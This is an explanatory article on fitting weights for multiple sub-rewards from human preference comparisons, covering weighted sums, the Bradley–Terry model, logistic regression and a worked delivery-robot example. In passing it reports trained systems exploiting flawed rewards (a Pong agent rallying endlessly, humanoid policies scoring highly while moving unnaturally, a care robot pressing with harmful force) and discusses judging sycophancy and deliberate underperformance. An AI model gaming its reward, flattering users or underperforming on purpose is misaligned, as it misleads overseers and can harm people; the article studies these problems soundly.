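# Learning from human preferences how to weight several rewards in one objective

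## What it means to learn reward weights from preferences

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-reward behaviour becomes more common. The system chooses what to do in each situation using a rule called its policy, which is usually a neural network. Somebody has to supply the reward, and in most practical tasks that person cares about several things at once. For a self-driving car, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everybody outside the car.

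To learn reward weights from preferences, designers first write a separate scoring function, called a sub-reward, for each consideration. People then compare pairs of behaviours and say which is better. A fitting procedure uses these comparisons to work out how much weight each sub-reward should get, and the system trains on the weighted sum. Roboticists used the idea first. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) apply a version of it to language models in *From Constitutions to Control*, where they score a model's responses on dozens of written criteria and fit a weight to each.

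### Why training needs one number

A training algorithm has to tell whether a change to the policy was an improvement. As Knox and colleagues describe it, the usual method is to score each policy by the average total reward of the behaviour it produces and count the policy with the higher score as better. Many algorithms then alternate between estimating that score and changing the policy to raise it. If speed and distance from people were scored separately, a robot that became faster but passed closer to people would raise one score and lower the other, and the two scores alone would not determine whether to keep the change.

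Some researchers hold that a single reward is always enough. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) traces this view to Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", the hypothesis that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single signal. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues disagree in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021). They argue that some human preferences do not fit an additive reward, and they prefer to compute a range of policies and let people choose among them. Under either view, someone must decide how much each reward is worth relative to the others before a standard algorithm can run.

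### Two routes past a pedestrian

A delivery robot on a pavement might have two sub-rewards, each ranging from 0 to 1. One scores speed and the other scores clearance, the room the robot leaves to pedestrians. Route A saves time by passing close to a pedestrian, while route B swings wide. A route's reward profile is the list of scores it receives.

| Route | Speed | Clearance | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
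|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Although the numbers above are invented, robots do face this conflict between speed and comfort. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) had 32 volunteers walk towards a wheeled robot in a hallway and rate their comfort from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.04 when the robot moved at 1.4 metres per second, about walking pace, and 3.56 at twice that speed. Comfort also rose with distance, steeply around half a metre and then hardly at all. The correlations were moderate. The volunteers were mostly in their twenties and liked robots, so people who like robots less might well be less comfortable.

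The last two columns of the table are weighted sums. For a behaviour $x$ and $m$ sub-rewards $r_1, \dots, r_m$ with weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$, the formula is

$$R(x) = w_1 r_1(x) + w_2 r_2(x) + \dots + w_m r_m(x).$$

With equal weights, Route A therefore gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. In a real system, the robot usually receives rewards at each step as it moves. Weighting the sub-rewards at every step gives the same result as adding up each one over the whole trip and then weighting the totals.

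Liu, Kong and Zhang (2026) apply this formula to robot arms in *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration (Student Abstract)*, using sub-rewards written by a language model. They require the weights to be non-negative and to add up to one. The set of all such weight lists is called the simplex. For two sub-rewards, it is a line segment along which the speed weight runs from 0 to 1 and the clearance weight is the remainder. The restriction excludes little of value when every sub-reward measures something good. Shi and Knox (2026) point out in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that only the direction of the weight list matters for the ranking. Multiplying every weight by ten also multiplies every sum by ten, so the order of the routes stays the same.

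What decides between A and B is thus the ratio of the weights. Compared with B, route A gains 0.4 in speed and gives up 0.5 in clearance. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the loss of one unit of clearance needs 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, units of speed to make up for it. This is the trade-off rate. At that rate the lost clearance costs about 0.21 in speed, A offers 0.4, and A wins. With equal weights the price is 0.5, more than A offers, and B wins. The two routes tie where

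$$0.4\,w_{\text{speed}} = 0.5\,(1 - w_{\text{speed}}),$$

that is, at a speed weight of 5/9, or about 0.556.

Suppose a resident watches both routes and says B is better. If the two sub-rewards cover what she cares about and she has not made a mistake, her speed weight is below 0.556. Her one answer rules out more than two-fifths of the possible weights without her having to name a number. Shi and Knox base their whole method on this step. Each answer removes the weights that contradict it, until the remaining region is as small as the designer wants.

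Some pairs yield no cut. Suppose route C scores 0.4 on speed and 0.6 on clearance. Both scores are 0.1 lower than B's, so C's weighted sum is also 0.1 lower for any weights on the simplex. Anyone who wants both speed and clearance will prefer B to C, so the answer doesn't show how they weigh one against the other. An option is Pareto-optimal when no available option is at least as good on every sub-reward and better on one. Among these three routes, A and B are Pareto-optimal and C is not. A weighted sum with positive weights always picks a Pareto-optimal option, but some Pareto-optimal options do not maximize the sum under any weights.

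### From answers to probabilities

Real people slip, hesitate and contradict themselves, and a strict cut would let one careless answer exclude the right weights for good. The common remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability:

$$P(\text{B preferred to A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(B) - R(A))}}.$$

The probability is one half when the two rewards are equal, and it approaches one as B's reward rises further above the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

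For a weighted sum, the formula needs only the difference vector, which is the preferred route's reward profile minus the other's. If the resident prefers B, this vector is (0.5 − 0.9, 0.7 − 0.2) = (−0.4, 0.5). Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results gives the difference in reward. With equal weights of 0.5, the difference is −0.2 + 0.25 = 0.05, and the predicted chance that she picks B is 51 per cent. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the difference is −0.13, and the predicted chance is 47 per cent.

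Both predictions are close to a coin toss, even though the routes are very different, because weights that add up to one, applied to scores between 0 and 1, can never produce a large difference. Multiplying the equal weights by twenty, to 10 and 10, raises the predicted chance of choosing B to 73 per cent. Multiplying 0.7 and 0.3 by twenty raises the predicted chance of choosing A to 93 per cent. Fitting therefore has to estimate both the ratio of the weights, which represents what people want, and their overall size, which represents how reliably people choose it, even if the designer later rescales the weights to add up to one.

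The model is a contested assumption about human error. Christiano and colleagues modified it by assuming that one answer in ten is random, since people make mistakes even when the better option is obvious. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, call the assumption limiting. They keep it for simulated human answers, but when a language model judges, they also try the strict cuts described above.

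### Tuning by hand, or learning the whole reward

The oldest way to get weights is to guess them, train a policy, watch what it does and guess again. Knox and colleagues asked researchers who had published reward functions for self-driving cars how they had chosen them. All eight teams that answered had written down a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error. In seven of the nine published reward functions for which the scores could be calculated, a car that crashes halfway to its destination scored higher than one that stays parked. Nobody would prefer the crash, so checking this one comparison would have exposed the fault before any training.

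Hand tuning requires no comparisons, and the finished reward is easy to read. But Hayes and colleagues call it a "semi-blind manual process" because the engineer sees the results of only the few settings she tries, and doubling the weight on a power plant's output need not double the output. She also ends up making trade-offs that should be decided by other people, such as the government accountable for a reservoir's floods. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) add in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that rewards made this way overfit to the learning algorithm the designer used and may fail with another.

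Guessing reward weights is hard even for specialists, as an experiment by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) shows in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven practitioners, all with advanced degrees, set eight weights for a simulated moon lander to match an expert's choices between pairs of video clips. Five of them could see how their weights scored each clip. They changed the weights 50 times on average, and the landers trained on their final rewards touched down on the pad 20 per cent of the time. The other six also saw one figure for how well their weights agreed with the expert overall. They made 44 changes on average, and their landers reached 63 per cent. With groups this small, the size of the gap is uncertain. All eleven had the expert's comparisons, but the hard part was turning them into weights by eye, and a fitting procedure can do that step automatically.

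Choosing the weights still involves guesswork when a language model writes the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward, then revises it based on how the trained policy behaves. Most of the rewards are again weighted sums, and the later rounds mostly adjust the coefficients. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that even when a language model was given an extremely detailed description of the intended reward, it often wrote one that was no better aligned than the one it wrote with no description.

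At the other extreme, designers can drop the sub-rewards and let one neural network learn the entire reward from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues made this practical in 2017. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Christiano's group showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, trained a network to predict their choices, and used its output as the reward. With about 700 comparisons, this method nearly matched training on the true reward in a set of simulated robot tasks. Results on Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The most telling example was the backflip, because its sub-rewards would be hard to specify. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do it from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

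The drawback is that nobody can interpret the result. A network might score route B above route A because of clearance, or because of the colour of the pavement along the wider route. Gaebler and colleagues raise the same problem for language models. They argue that a judgement that one response is better combines many considerations into a single verdict, which obscures what is being rewarded and makes it hard to change one part of the reward without collecting new judgements.

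A weighted sum of sub-rewards sits between these two. It needs less data than a network because it has only a handful of unknowns, rather than thousands or more. If the true reward is a weighted sum of $p$ features, comparisons among as few as $p + 1$ well-chosen behaviours can be enough in the best case, according to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The delivery robot would need three routes. The same paper notes that significantly more behaviours are needed in practice, because nobody knows in advance whether the reward is linear or which behaviours to compare. A designer can also read the weights and raise the one on clearance without changing the rest.

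The approach gives up flexibility because the weights can only change the relative importance of sub-rewards that somebody has already written. If residents dislike the robot's noise but no sub-reward measures noise, comparisons cannot add it to the reward, however many are collected. The fit may instead penalize speed, because fast robots tend to be loud. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) tried a compromise in a driving simulation. They kept the hand-written features and added one that a neural network learned from the same comparisons. This improved predictions of people's choices, but the learned feature has no plain name.

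### The order of operations

The first step is to choose the sub-rewards. Shi and Knox have designers list what they want and ask why each item matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". The designers then find a measurable quantity to represent each underlying goal.

Next, a judge compares outcomes. In a pandemic example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the judge decides whether few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown are better than more cases under looser rules. The judge has to be able to perceive how the options differ. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for straining a robot's motors from their test tasks because people can't see motor force in a video.

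Once the weights are fitted, the policy can train on the weighted sum of rewards, though in practice these two steps often alternate. Liu and colleagues start from a policy trained with equal weights, fit the weights to people's preferences, update the policy, and repeat if the preferences shift. There is good reason to keep collecting preferences during training, at least when a neural network learns the reward. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the start of training, their system for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies.

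The last step is to watch what the trained system does, because a high reward does not guarantee good behavior. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that nine of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid earned more than three-quarters of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but the two raters, who also wrote the study, found all nine unnatural. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

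## The sub-rewards and what a weight on them means

Engineers write some sub-rewards as formulas. Others come from a network trained on human scores, from a language model that grades responses, or from code that a language model writes. Each source has its own faults, and someone reading the weights can mistake some of these faults for human preferences.

### Where sub-rewards come from

Roboticists usually write sub-rewards, which they call features, by hand. Each feature is a formula that takes the state of the robot and its surroundings and gives a number at each moment. Katz and colleagues used four for their simulated car: keeping to the lane, keeping up speed, pointing along the road and avoiding the other car. If v is the car's speed and full speed is 1, the speed feature is −(v − 1)², which is zero at full speed and falls faster the more the car slows.

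Each formula contains a judgement that changing its weight cannot undo. For instance, the heading feature penalises facing backwards more than facing sideways, and a driver who thinks both are equally bad cannot correct this by changing the weight. A list of features can also include some that are irrelevant to the task. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a robot arm that carries a utensil past a stove and a person, but the list of candidate features also includes four irrelevant objects: a sponge, a banana, a soup can and a sugar box. A robot that learns from a handful of demonstrations can assign weights to such objects by coincidence.

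For language models, designers can train a network to imitate human ratings. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected 21,362 responses that people had scored from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They added a layer to a language model. The layer takes the model's internal state at the end of a response as input and has five outputs, called rating heads, which each give a number for one attribute.

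Disagreements among raters carry over to the heads trained on their ratings. The raters' agreement was at first only 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Clearer guidelines and heavy filtering raised these to 0.79 and 0.43. Some of that gain is automatic, because the team removed the responses whose helpfulness scores differed most.

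A rubric item is a written criterion. A grading model reads the prompt, the response and the criterion, and returns a score, often yes or no. Items are easy to write, so rubrics accumulate trivial ones. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every item has equal weight, and an answer that gets the capital of France wrong beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Having experts set the weights does not reliably prevent this. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compares experts' weights with a panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. The two agreed only weakly on average, and in 10 of 48 rubrics the experts tended to give more weight to criteria the panel rated less necessary.

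Language models can also write the sub-rewards as code. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a model a task description and the simulator's source code, and it writes small Python functions, called modules, that each score one aspect of the task. Some modules crash because they refer to variables that do not exist. Others run but reward the wrong thing, or produce numbers far larger or smaller than the rest.

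### Four requirements for rubric items

Gaebler and colleagues based their rubric on Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, a statement of how the models should behave. They set four requirements for the rubric, most of which would apply equally well to a robot's features.

First, the rubric should cover all the behaviour that matters. Their rubric scores accuracy and clarity as well as political argument, because changing the weight on one behaviour can also change behaviours the rubric doesn't score.

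Coherence means that each item captures a single behaviour. An early draft had one item for political balance. The team replaced it with two, one for how fully a response develops left-leaning arguments and one for how fully it develops right-leaning arguments. Together, the two items distinguish a response that argues both sides from one that argues neither.

Monotonicity means that a higher score always indicates more of the behaviour. The rubric therefore scores excessive harshness and excessive softness separately. On a single scale from too harsh to too soft, the best feedback would be in the middle, but any nonzero weight would favour one end.

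An item is judgeable if a grader can score it consistently from the information it has. The team dropped an item on deliberate underperformance because a grader cannot detect it from a single response without knowing what the model is capable of. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is also hard to judge from one response because praise may be deserved. The grader therefore obtains a second response to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed and checks whether the model's judgement has changed.

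The finished rubric has 329 items, but the team used only 89 in its experiments. Most of the others hardly varied among the responses. If two responses score the same on an item, its entry in the difference vector is zero, so comparing them gives no information about the item's weight. A longer rubric leaves fewer behaviours unmeasured, but it needs more comparisons and its items are more likely to overlap.

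### Scale

Suppose the delivery robot's engineer starts to measure speed from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1. Route A's speed score goes from 0.9 to 90, and route B's from 0.5 to 50. A resident who gave speed and clearance equal weights of 0.5 has not changed her mind, but her speed weight now has to be 0.005, a hundred times smaller. For any positive number $c$,

$$w_k\, r_k = \frac{w_k}{c}\,(c\, r_k).$$

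If the engineer forgets to adjust the weight, route A scores 45.1 and route B 25.35, and clearance has almost no influence. If he does adjust it and then rescales both weights to add up to one, they become about 0.01 for speed and 0.99 for clearance. That looks like indifference to speed, although the resident would make the same choices as before. A weight is the value of one unit of a sub-reward, so interpreting it requires knowing the unit.

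People handle this badly when they have to state weights directly. Decision analysts often score each attribute from its worst to its best available outcome. If the available routes leave pedestrians between half a metre and one metre of clearance, moving from worst to best gains half a metre. If the range is half a metre to three metres, the gain is two and a half metres, so clearance should get a larger weight. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) found that when people rated importance directly, their weights did not respond to the range. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found that people did adjust, but by less than the theory requires, and that the error was smaller when a regression estimated the weights than when people stated ratios. These results favour learning weights from choices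 between whole behaviours, because a judge can compare two routes without thinking about units.

### Standardisation

Designers often standardise sub-rewards to put them on a common scale. For each sub-reward, they subtract its average over some set of behaviours and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Subtracting the average doesn't affect comparisons between two behaviours, because both scores change by the same amount. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the unit, so a weight now measures the effect of a difference that is typical for that set.

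*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) applies this to people's choices between two chatbot answers, only one of which drew on stored facts about them. Of twelve features, the number of headings got the largest standardised weight (0.65), followed by relative length (0.57) and the relevance of the stored facts (0.39). A standardised weight depends partly on how much the feature typically differs between the two answers. The typical difference in headings across the 291 pairs went with a larger shift in choice than the typical difference in relevance did, but this doesn't mean that people care more about headings than about relevance. If the answers all had about the same number of headings, the standardised weight on headings would be small.

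The choice of data can change a trade-off substantially. Wang and colleagues compare human scores in their own dataset with those in an older one. The standard deviation of helpfulness was 0.98 in the older data and 1.27 in the newer, while that of verbosity fell from 0.93 to 0.76. If a designer gives the two standardised scores equal weights, one point of verbosity is worth about 1.05 points of helpfulness on the older data and about 1.68 on the newer, so the same weights favour long answers much more. Anyone who publishes standardised weights should therefore also publish the averages and standard deviations, and keep them fixed when scoring new behaviour.

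### Overlap

When two sub-rewards rise and fall together, comparisons determine their joint effect but not how to divide it between them. Suppose the engineer adds a third sub-reward, calm, which scores how little pedestrians flinch or step aside. In every route the residents compare, calm happens to equal clearance. A new route D swings wide but lurches, so it scores 0.5 on speed, 0.7 on clearance and 0.2 on calm.

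| Weights on speed, clearance and calm | Route A | Route B | Route D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.475 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

All three sets of weights fit the residents' answers about A and B equally well, and more answers about similar routes would not separate them, however many we collected. But the first set ranks D above A, and the other two rank it below. Only a comparison in which clearance and calm do not change together can settle whether D ranks above A.

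Real sub-rewards are seldom perfectly correlated, but they can come close. In the data of Wang and colleagues, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness is 0.94. In an ordinary linear regression, a correlation that high makes the margin of error on each weight about three times as wide as it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. The regression may still estimate the sum of the two weights precisely. A large weight on helpfulness and a small one on correctness therefore wouldn't show that the judges were indifferent to correctness.

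Overlap causes a different problem, double counting, when nobody fits the weights. With equal weights, three items that describe the same virtue give it triple credit. In another of the worked cases from Yang and colleagues, this lets a less informative answer win. Fitting largely corrects the double counting because the items' combined weight has to match people's choices, but the way that weight is split among them remains arbitrary.

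Several methods try to limit the damage without human comparisons. *MatrixReward* (2026) gives an item less weight when its results closely track those of other items. Because this correlation doesn't measure importance, the method combines the result with importance weights set in advance. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes random items during training so that the policy cannot rely on any one of them, and it groups items with similar wording so that they are removed together. If three copies of an item are each removed independently half the time, all three are absent only one time in eight, but if they are removed as a group, all three are absent half the time. Grouping by wording can still miss items that are worded differently but rise and fall together.

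### Omission

When no sub-reward measures the delivery robot's noise, the fit may blame speed for it, and the error can be large. Suppose residents gain 0.5 from each unit of speed and lose 0.4 from each unit of noise, and each unit of speed brings 0.8 units of noise. The fitted speed weight then comes out at

$$0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.18.$$

This weight predicts the residents' choices perfectly as long as speed and noise stay related in this way. If the company fits quiet tyres, the right speed weight is close to 0.5, but the robot still trains on 0.18 and goes more slowly than anybody wants.

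*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes how a learned reward can predict preferences almost perfectly on test comparisons and still lead to poor behaviour when a policy is trained on it. The test comparisons contain the same accidental correlations as the training ones, but optimisation pushes the policy towards high reward wherever it occurs, including in situations where those correlations no longer hold. Accurate predictions therefore do not prove that the list of sub-rewards is complete.

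Training can also change behaviour that no sub-reward measures. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on a learned reward minus a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The objective had no separate term for confidence, so the designers could not hold confidence steady while they changed length.

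### Learning the missing sub-reward

In 2021, Katz and colleagues made an early attempt to fill such gaps by learning an extra driving feature from the comparisons themselves. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions about which of two manoeuvres a simulated car should make, then 75 standard questions used as the test. A small neural network computed the extra feature from the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance from the other car. The researchers trained the network and the weights on all five features together, and limited the network's output to between −1 and 1 so that its scale would match that of the hand-written features.

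The fifth feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2 to 21 per cent. It did not improve them for the driver whose choices the original four features already predicted best. With only those four, the best manoeuvre was nearly identical for almost every driver. Adding the fifth produced visibly different driving styles, but the manoeuvre for the driver whose predictions had not improved was unsafe.

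The learned feature also shows that a network can introduce overlap and omission. It mostly recombined heading, speed and collision avoidance, which the hand-written features already covered. For some drivers it favoured turning right, and a large weight on the hand-written heading feature cancelled this out, so neither feature's weight made sense alone. The network's inputs included the distance to the other car but not whether that car was ahead or behind. When the researchers added a related input for one driver, a preference for being in front appeared. The study covered a single traffic situation and based its questions on the hand-written features alone, so the questions may have missed situations that would have revealed what was lacking.

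Later robotics work often teaches the missing feature before fitting the reward. In Feature Expansive Reward Learning, a person guides the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets people rearrange the scene instead, and warns that a learner can fit a correction perfectly and still learn the wrong feature. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) learns features, then fits the reward to comparisons in which people may also call two states equivalent.

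For text, a language model can describe features in plain words, unlike Katz's network, which produced a feature with no name. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) had a model write yes-or-no descriptions of responses and kept those that best helped another model reconstruct the text. Preference models built on these descriptions matched or beat ones built on features written by experts. However, people may have chosen a response for a reason other than the one a feature names, and correlated features are still a problem.

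### Weighting code without human comparisons

MLREF handles both the sub-rewards and the weights differently, without any person comparing behaviours. After each round of training, a language model reviews the results and adds, deletes or rewrites modules. If every new version does clearly worse than the best so far, the system goes back to the previous collection of modules.

Each module's weight combines two scores. The first comes from the language model, which selects modules and proposes weights for them. The second is the correlation between the module's reward and the policy's performance during training, allowing for delay. The system smooths both scores across rounds, rescales them and adds them in a fixed proportion. It then picks the modules with the highest totals, giving a bonus to those it has rarely tried, and uses the totals as weights.

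On 17 simulated robot tasks, this system beat the better of two earlier systems by an average of 25 per cent in locomotion and 7 per cent in manipulation. The margin varied considerably between tasks, and the system came first on only two of the ten manipulation tasks. When the language model set the weights alone, performance on three test tasks averaged 64 per cent of the full system's. Most of that drop came from one block-stacking task on which results varied widely between runs.

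The correlation score has two weaknesses. A module's output can rise with performance without helping to cause it. Correlation also ignores scale, so multiplying a module's output by ten leaves its score unchanged but, at the same weight, gives it ten times the influence. The language model has to detect and correct such mismatches itself. The method also needs a trusted measure of performance. Block stacking has one. But for a robot that has to choose between a faster trip and more room for pedestrians, somebody would first have to decide what counts as good performance, which is the judgement that comparisons are meant to provide.

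## Fitting the weights to comparisons

Once the sub-rewards are fixed, only the weights are unknown, and a designer can estimate them with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The calculation is quick, but a few comparisons can leave the weights largely undetermined, and the result depends on an assumption about how people judge.

### The likelihood

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the Bradley–Terry model from a simple account of human error. A person perceives each option's reward plus a random error, and chooses whichever option looks better. If the two errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each choice.

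Let $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ stand for the logistic function and $d_i$ for the difference vector of the $i$-th comparison. The model gives the answer that the person actually gave a probability of $\sigma(w \cdot d_i)$, where $w \cdot d_i$ is the difference in reward, calculated from the vector as before. If the errors in different answers are independent, the probability of all $n$ answers together is the product of these terms. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is

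$$\ell(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma(w \cdot d_i).$$

The best-fitting weights make the observed preferences most probable. Finding them is a logistic regression with one data point per comparison. It has no constant term, because anything that adds the same amount to both options' scores cancels out.

To find the maximum, a computer starts from some weights and repeatedly moves them in the direction in which the log-likelihood rises fastest. That direction is the gradient:

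$$\nabla \ell(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - \sigma(w \cdot d_i)\bigr)\, d_i.$$

Each comparison moves the weights along its own difference vector, in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the answer the person did not choose. A comparison that the model already predicts correctly with 99 per cent confidence therefore has almost no effect, while one that it gets badly wrong has nearly the full effect.

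The matrix of second derivatives is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(w \cdot d_i)\bigl(1 - \sigma(w \cdot d_i)\bigr)\, d_i d_i^{\top},$$

which means that the log-likelihood never curves upwards in any direction. Its negative, which the computer minimises, is therefore convex. There are no false peaks to get stuck on, so the starting point doesn't matter. A neural network that learns the whole reward has no such guarantee.

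### Three answers from one resident

Suppose a resident answers three questions about the delivery robot. The first is the choice of route B over route A.

| Answer | Speed | Clearance | What she chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.5 | More clearance, less speed |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | More speed, slightly less clearance |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | More clearance, less speed |

With both weights at zero, the model gives every answer a probability of one half, so the gradient is half the sum of the three vectors, or (−0.15, 0.4). Adding it to the weights gives −0.15 for speed and 0.4 for clearance. The speed weight is negative because the resident gave up speed in two of her three answers, although her second answer shows that she likes it. The new weights give that answer a probability of only 48 per cent, so its vector counts for more in the next gradient relative to the others. If the computer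 keeps taking such steps, the speed weight falls for six steps, to about −0.41, before it starts to rise. If the designer stopped while the weight was still negative, the robot would be rewarded for being slow.

Weights of 1 for speed and 1.5 for clearance agree with all three answers. The differences in reward are 0.35, 0.15 and 0.40, and the predicted probabilities of the answers are 59, 54 and 60 per cent. Multiplying both weights by ten raises the probabilities to 97, 82 and 98 per cent, and multiplying them by a hundred makes all three answers almost certain. The fit keeps improving as the weights grow, so no finite weights fit best. Statisticians call such data separable. This is common when someone answers a few questions consistently, or when there are many sub-rewards and few comparisons.

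The answers constrain the ratio more. If the weights sum to one and the speed weight is $s$, the first answer requires $s$ to be below about 0.556, as before. The second requires it to be above 0.25. The third requires it to be below 0.667, which the first already ensures. The speed weight therefore lies between 0.25 and about 0.556, so it takes between 0.8 and 3 units of speed to make up for one lost unit of clearance, which is still a wide range.

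### Regularisation and noise

The usual cure for runaway weights is regularisation, which charges the fit for large weights. A common form maximises

$$\ell(w) - \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{k} w_k^2,$$

where the designer chooses the penalty $\lambda$. This always has a single best answer, but with three comparisons the answer depends heavily on the penalty.

| Penalty λ | Speed weight | Clearance weight | Speed's share of the total | Predicted chance of answer 2 |
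|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.02 | 2.0 | about 0 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 4.0 | 7.1 | 0.36 | 62% |
| 0.001 | 12.5 | 16.4 | 0.43 | 89% |

With the strongest penalty, the robot is indifferent to speed and the fitted weights mispredict the resident's second answer. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, speed's share approaches 0.46. Regularisation therefore changes the trade-off rate as well as the size of the weights. With more data, a designer can hold back some answers and choose the penalty whose fitted weights predict them best. If the engineer measures speed from 0 to 100, the speed weight is a hundred times smaller and the penalty barely affects it, which is one reason to standardise first.

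Inconsistent answers also stop the weights from growing. Suppose the resident answers a fourth question by giving up 0.3 of clearance for 0.1 of speed. That would require speed's share of the total weight to be above 0.75, which contradicts her first answer. No weights fit all four answers, so the log-likelihood has a peak even without a penalty, at roughly 3.9 for speed and 4.7 for clearance. At these weights the fourth answer has a 26 per cent chance, which makes it a probable slip. Speed's share is 0.45, inside the earlier range.

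The contradiction shows how noisy her answers are. If her errors were twice as large and she cared twice as much about everything, she would give every answer with the same probability as before. A designer cannot distinguish these cases from comparisons alone, so the overall size of the weights measures the strength of her preferences relative to her errors. When a designer pools answers from people who want different things, their disagreement looks like error and also shrinks the weights.

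### What more answers cannot settle

Zeng and colleagues note that a set of comparisons generally has no unique best-fitting reward unless the reward of a reference option is already known. A weighted sum avoids part of this problem because it has no free constant, but the comparisons may still not determine the weights uniquely. If some list of numbers $u$ gives $u \cdot d_i = 0$ for every comparison, adding any multiple of $u$ to the weights leaves every prediction unchanged.

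Clearance and calm left a gap of this kind because they were equal in every route the residents compared. A less obvious gap appears if the engineer adds a penalty for each second the robot spends on the pavement and then shows people only ten-second clips. Both clips in a pair always incur the same penalty, so its entry in every difference vector is zero and no number of answers would reveal its weight.

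A designer can check for this before asking anyone for comparisons, by confirming that the difference vectors point in as many independent directions as there are sub-rewards. Without this check, the problem is easy to miss, because regularised fitting produces weights even when the comparisons don't determine them. If two sub-rewards are identical, for example, the squared penalty alone makes their weights equal, which could be mistaken for a finding about people's preferences.

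### Hinge loss and the Bayesian posterior

Logistic regression suits answers from people who make mistakes, since it uses the mistakes to estimate how reliable they are. If the ranking comes from a rule, there are no human errors to model, and a hinge loss may be a better choice:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\; 1 - w \cdot d_i).$$

The hinge loss for a comparison is zero when the better option leads by at least one point of reward, and it rises linearly as the lead falls below that. The required lead has to be above zero, because otherwise setting every weight to zero would satisfy every comparison. This loss is convex too. For the resident's first three answers, the smallest weights that bring it to zero are about 5.5 for speed and 6.4 for clearance. At these weights, her third answer has a lead of more than one point, so it doesn't affect them. The hinge loss gives no probabilities, so a designer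 can't use it to estimate how often a person would choose the other option.

Both methods return one list of weights. A Bayesian calculation returns a distribution over all of them. It starts with a prior $p(w)$, which describes how plausible each list was before the answers came in, and multiplies it by the likelihood:

$$p(w \mid \text{answers}) \propto p(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(w \cdot d_i).$$

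If the prior is normal with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$, the most probable weights are the same as those fitted with the squared penalty.

Suppose that every speed weight on the simplex is equally plausible at first, and that the resident is fairly reliable, so the designer multiplies the weights by 20 before calculating probabilities. After her first three answers, a speed weight of 0.2 is still 57 per cent as plausible as one of 0.4, while a weight of 0.7 is only 4 per cent as plausible. Strict cuts would have ruled out both 0.2 and 0.7, but here 0.2 remains plausible because only one answer counted against it, and that comparison was close.

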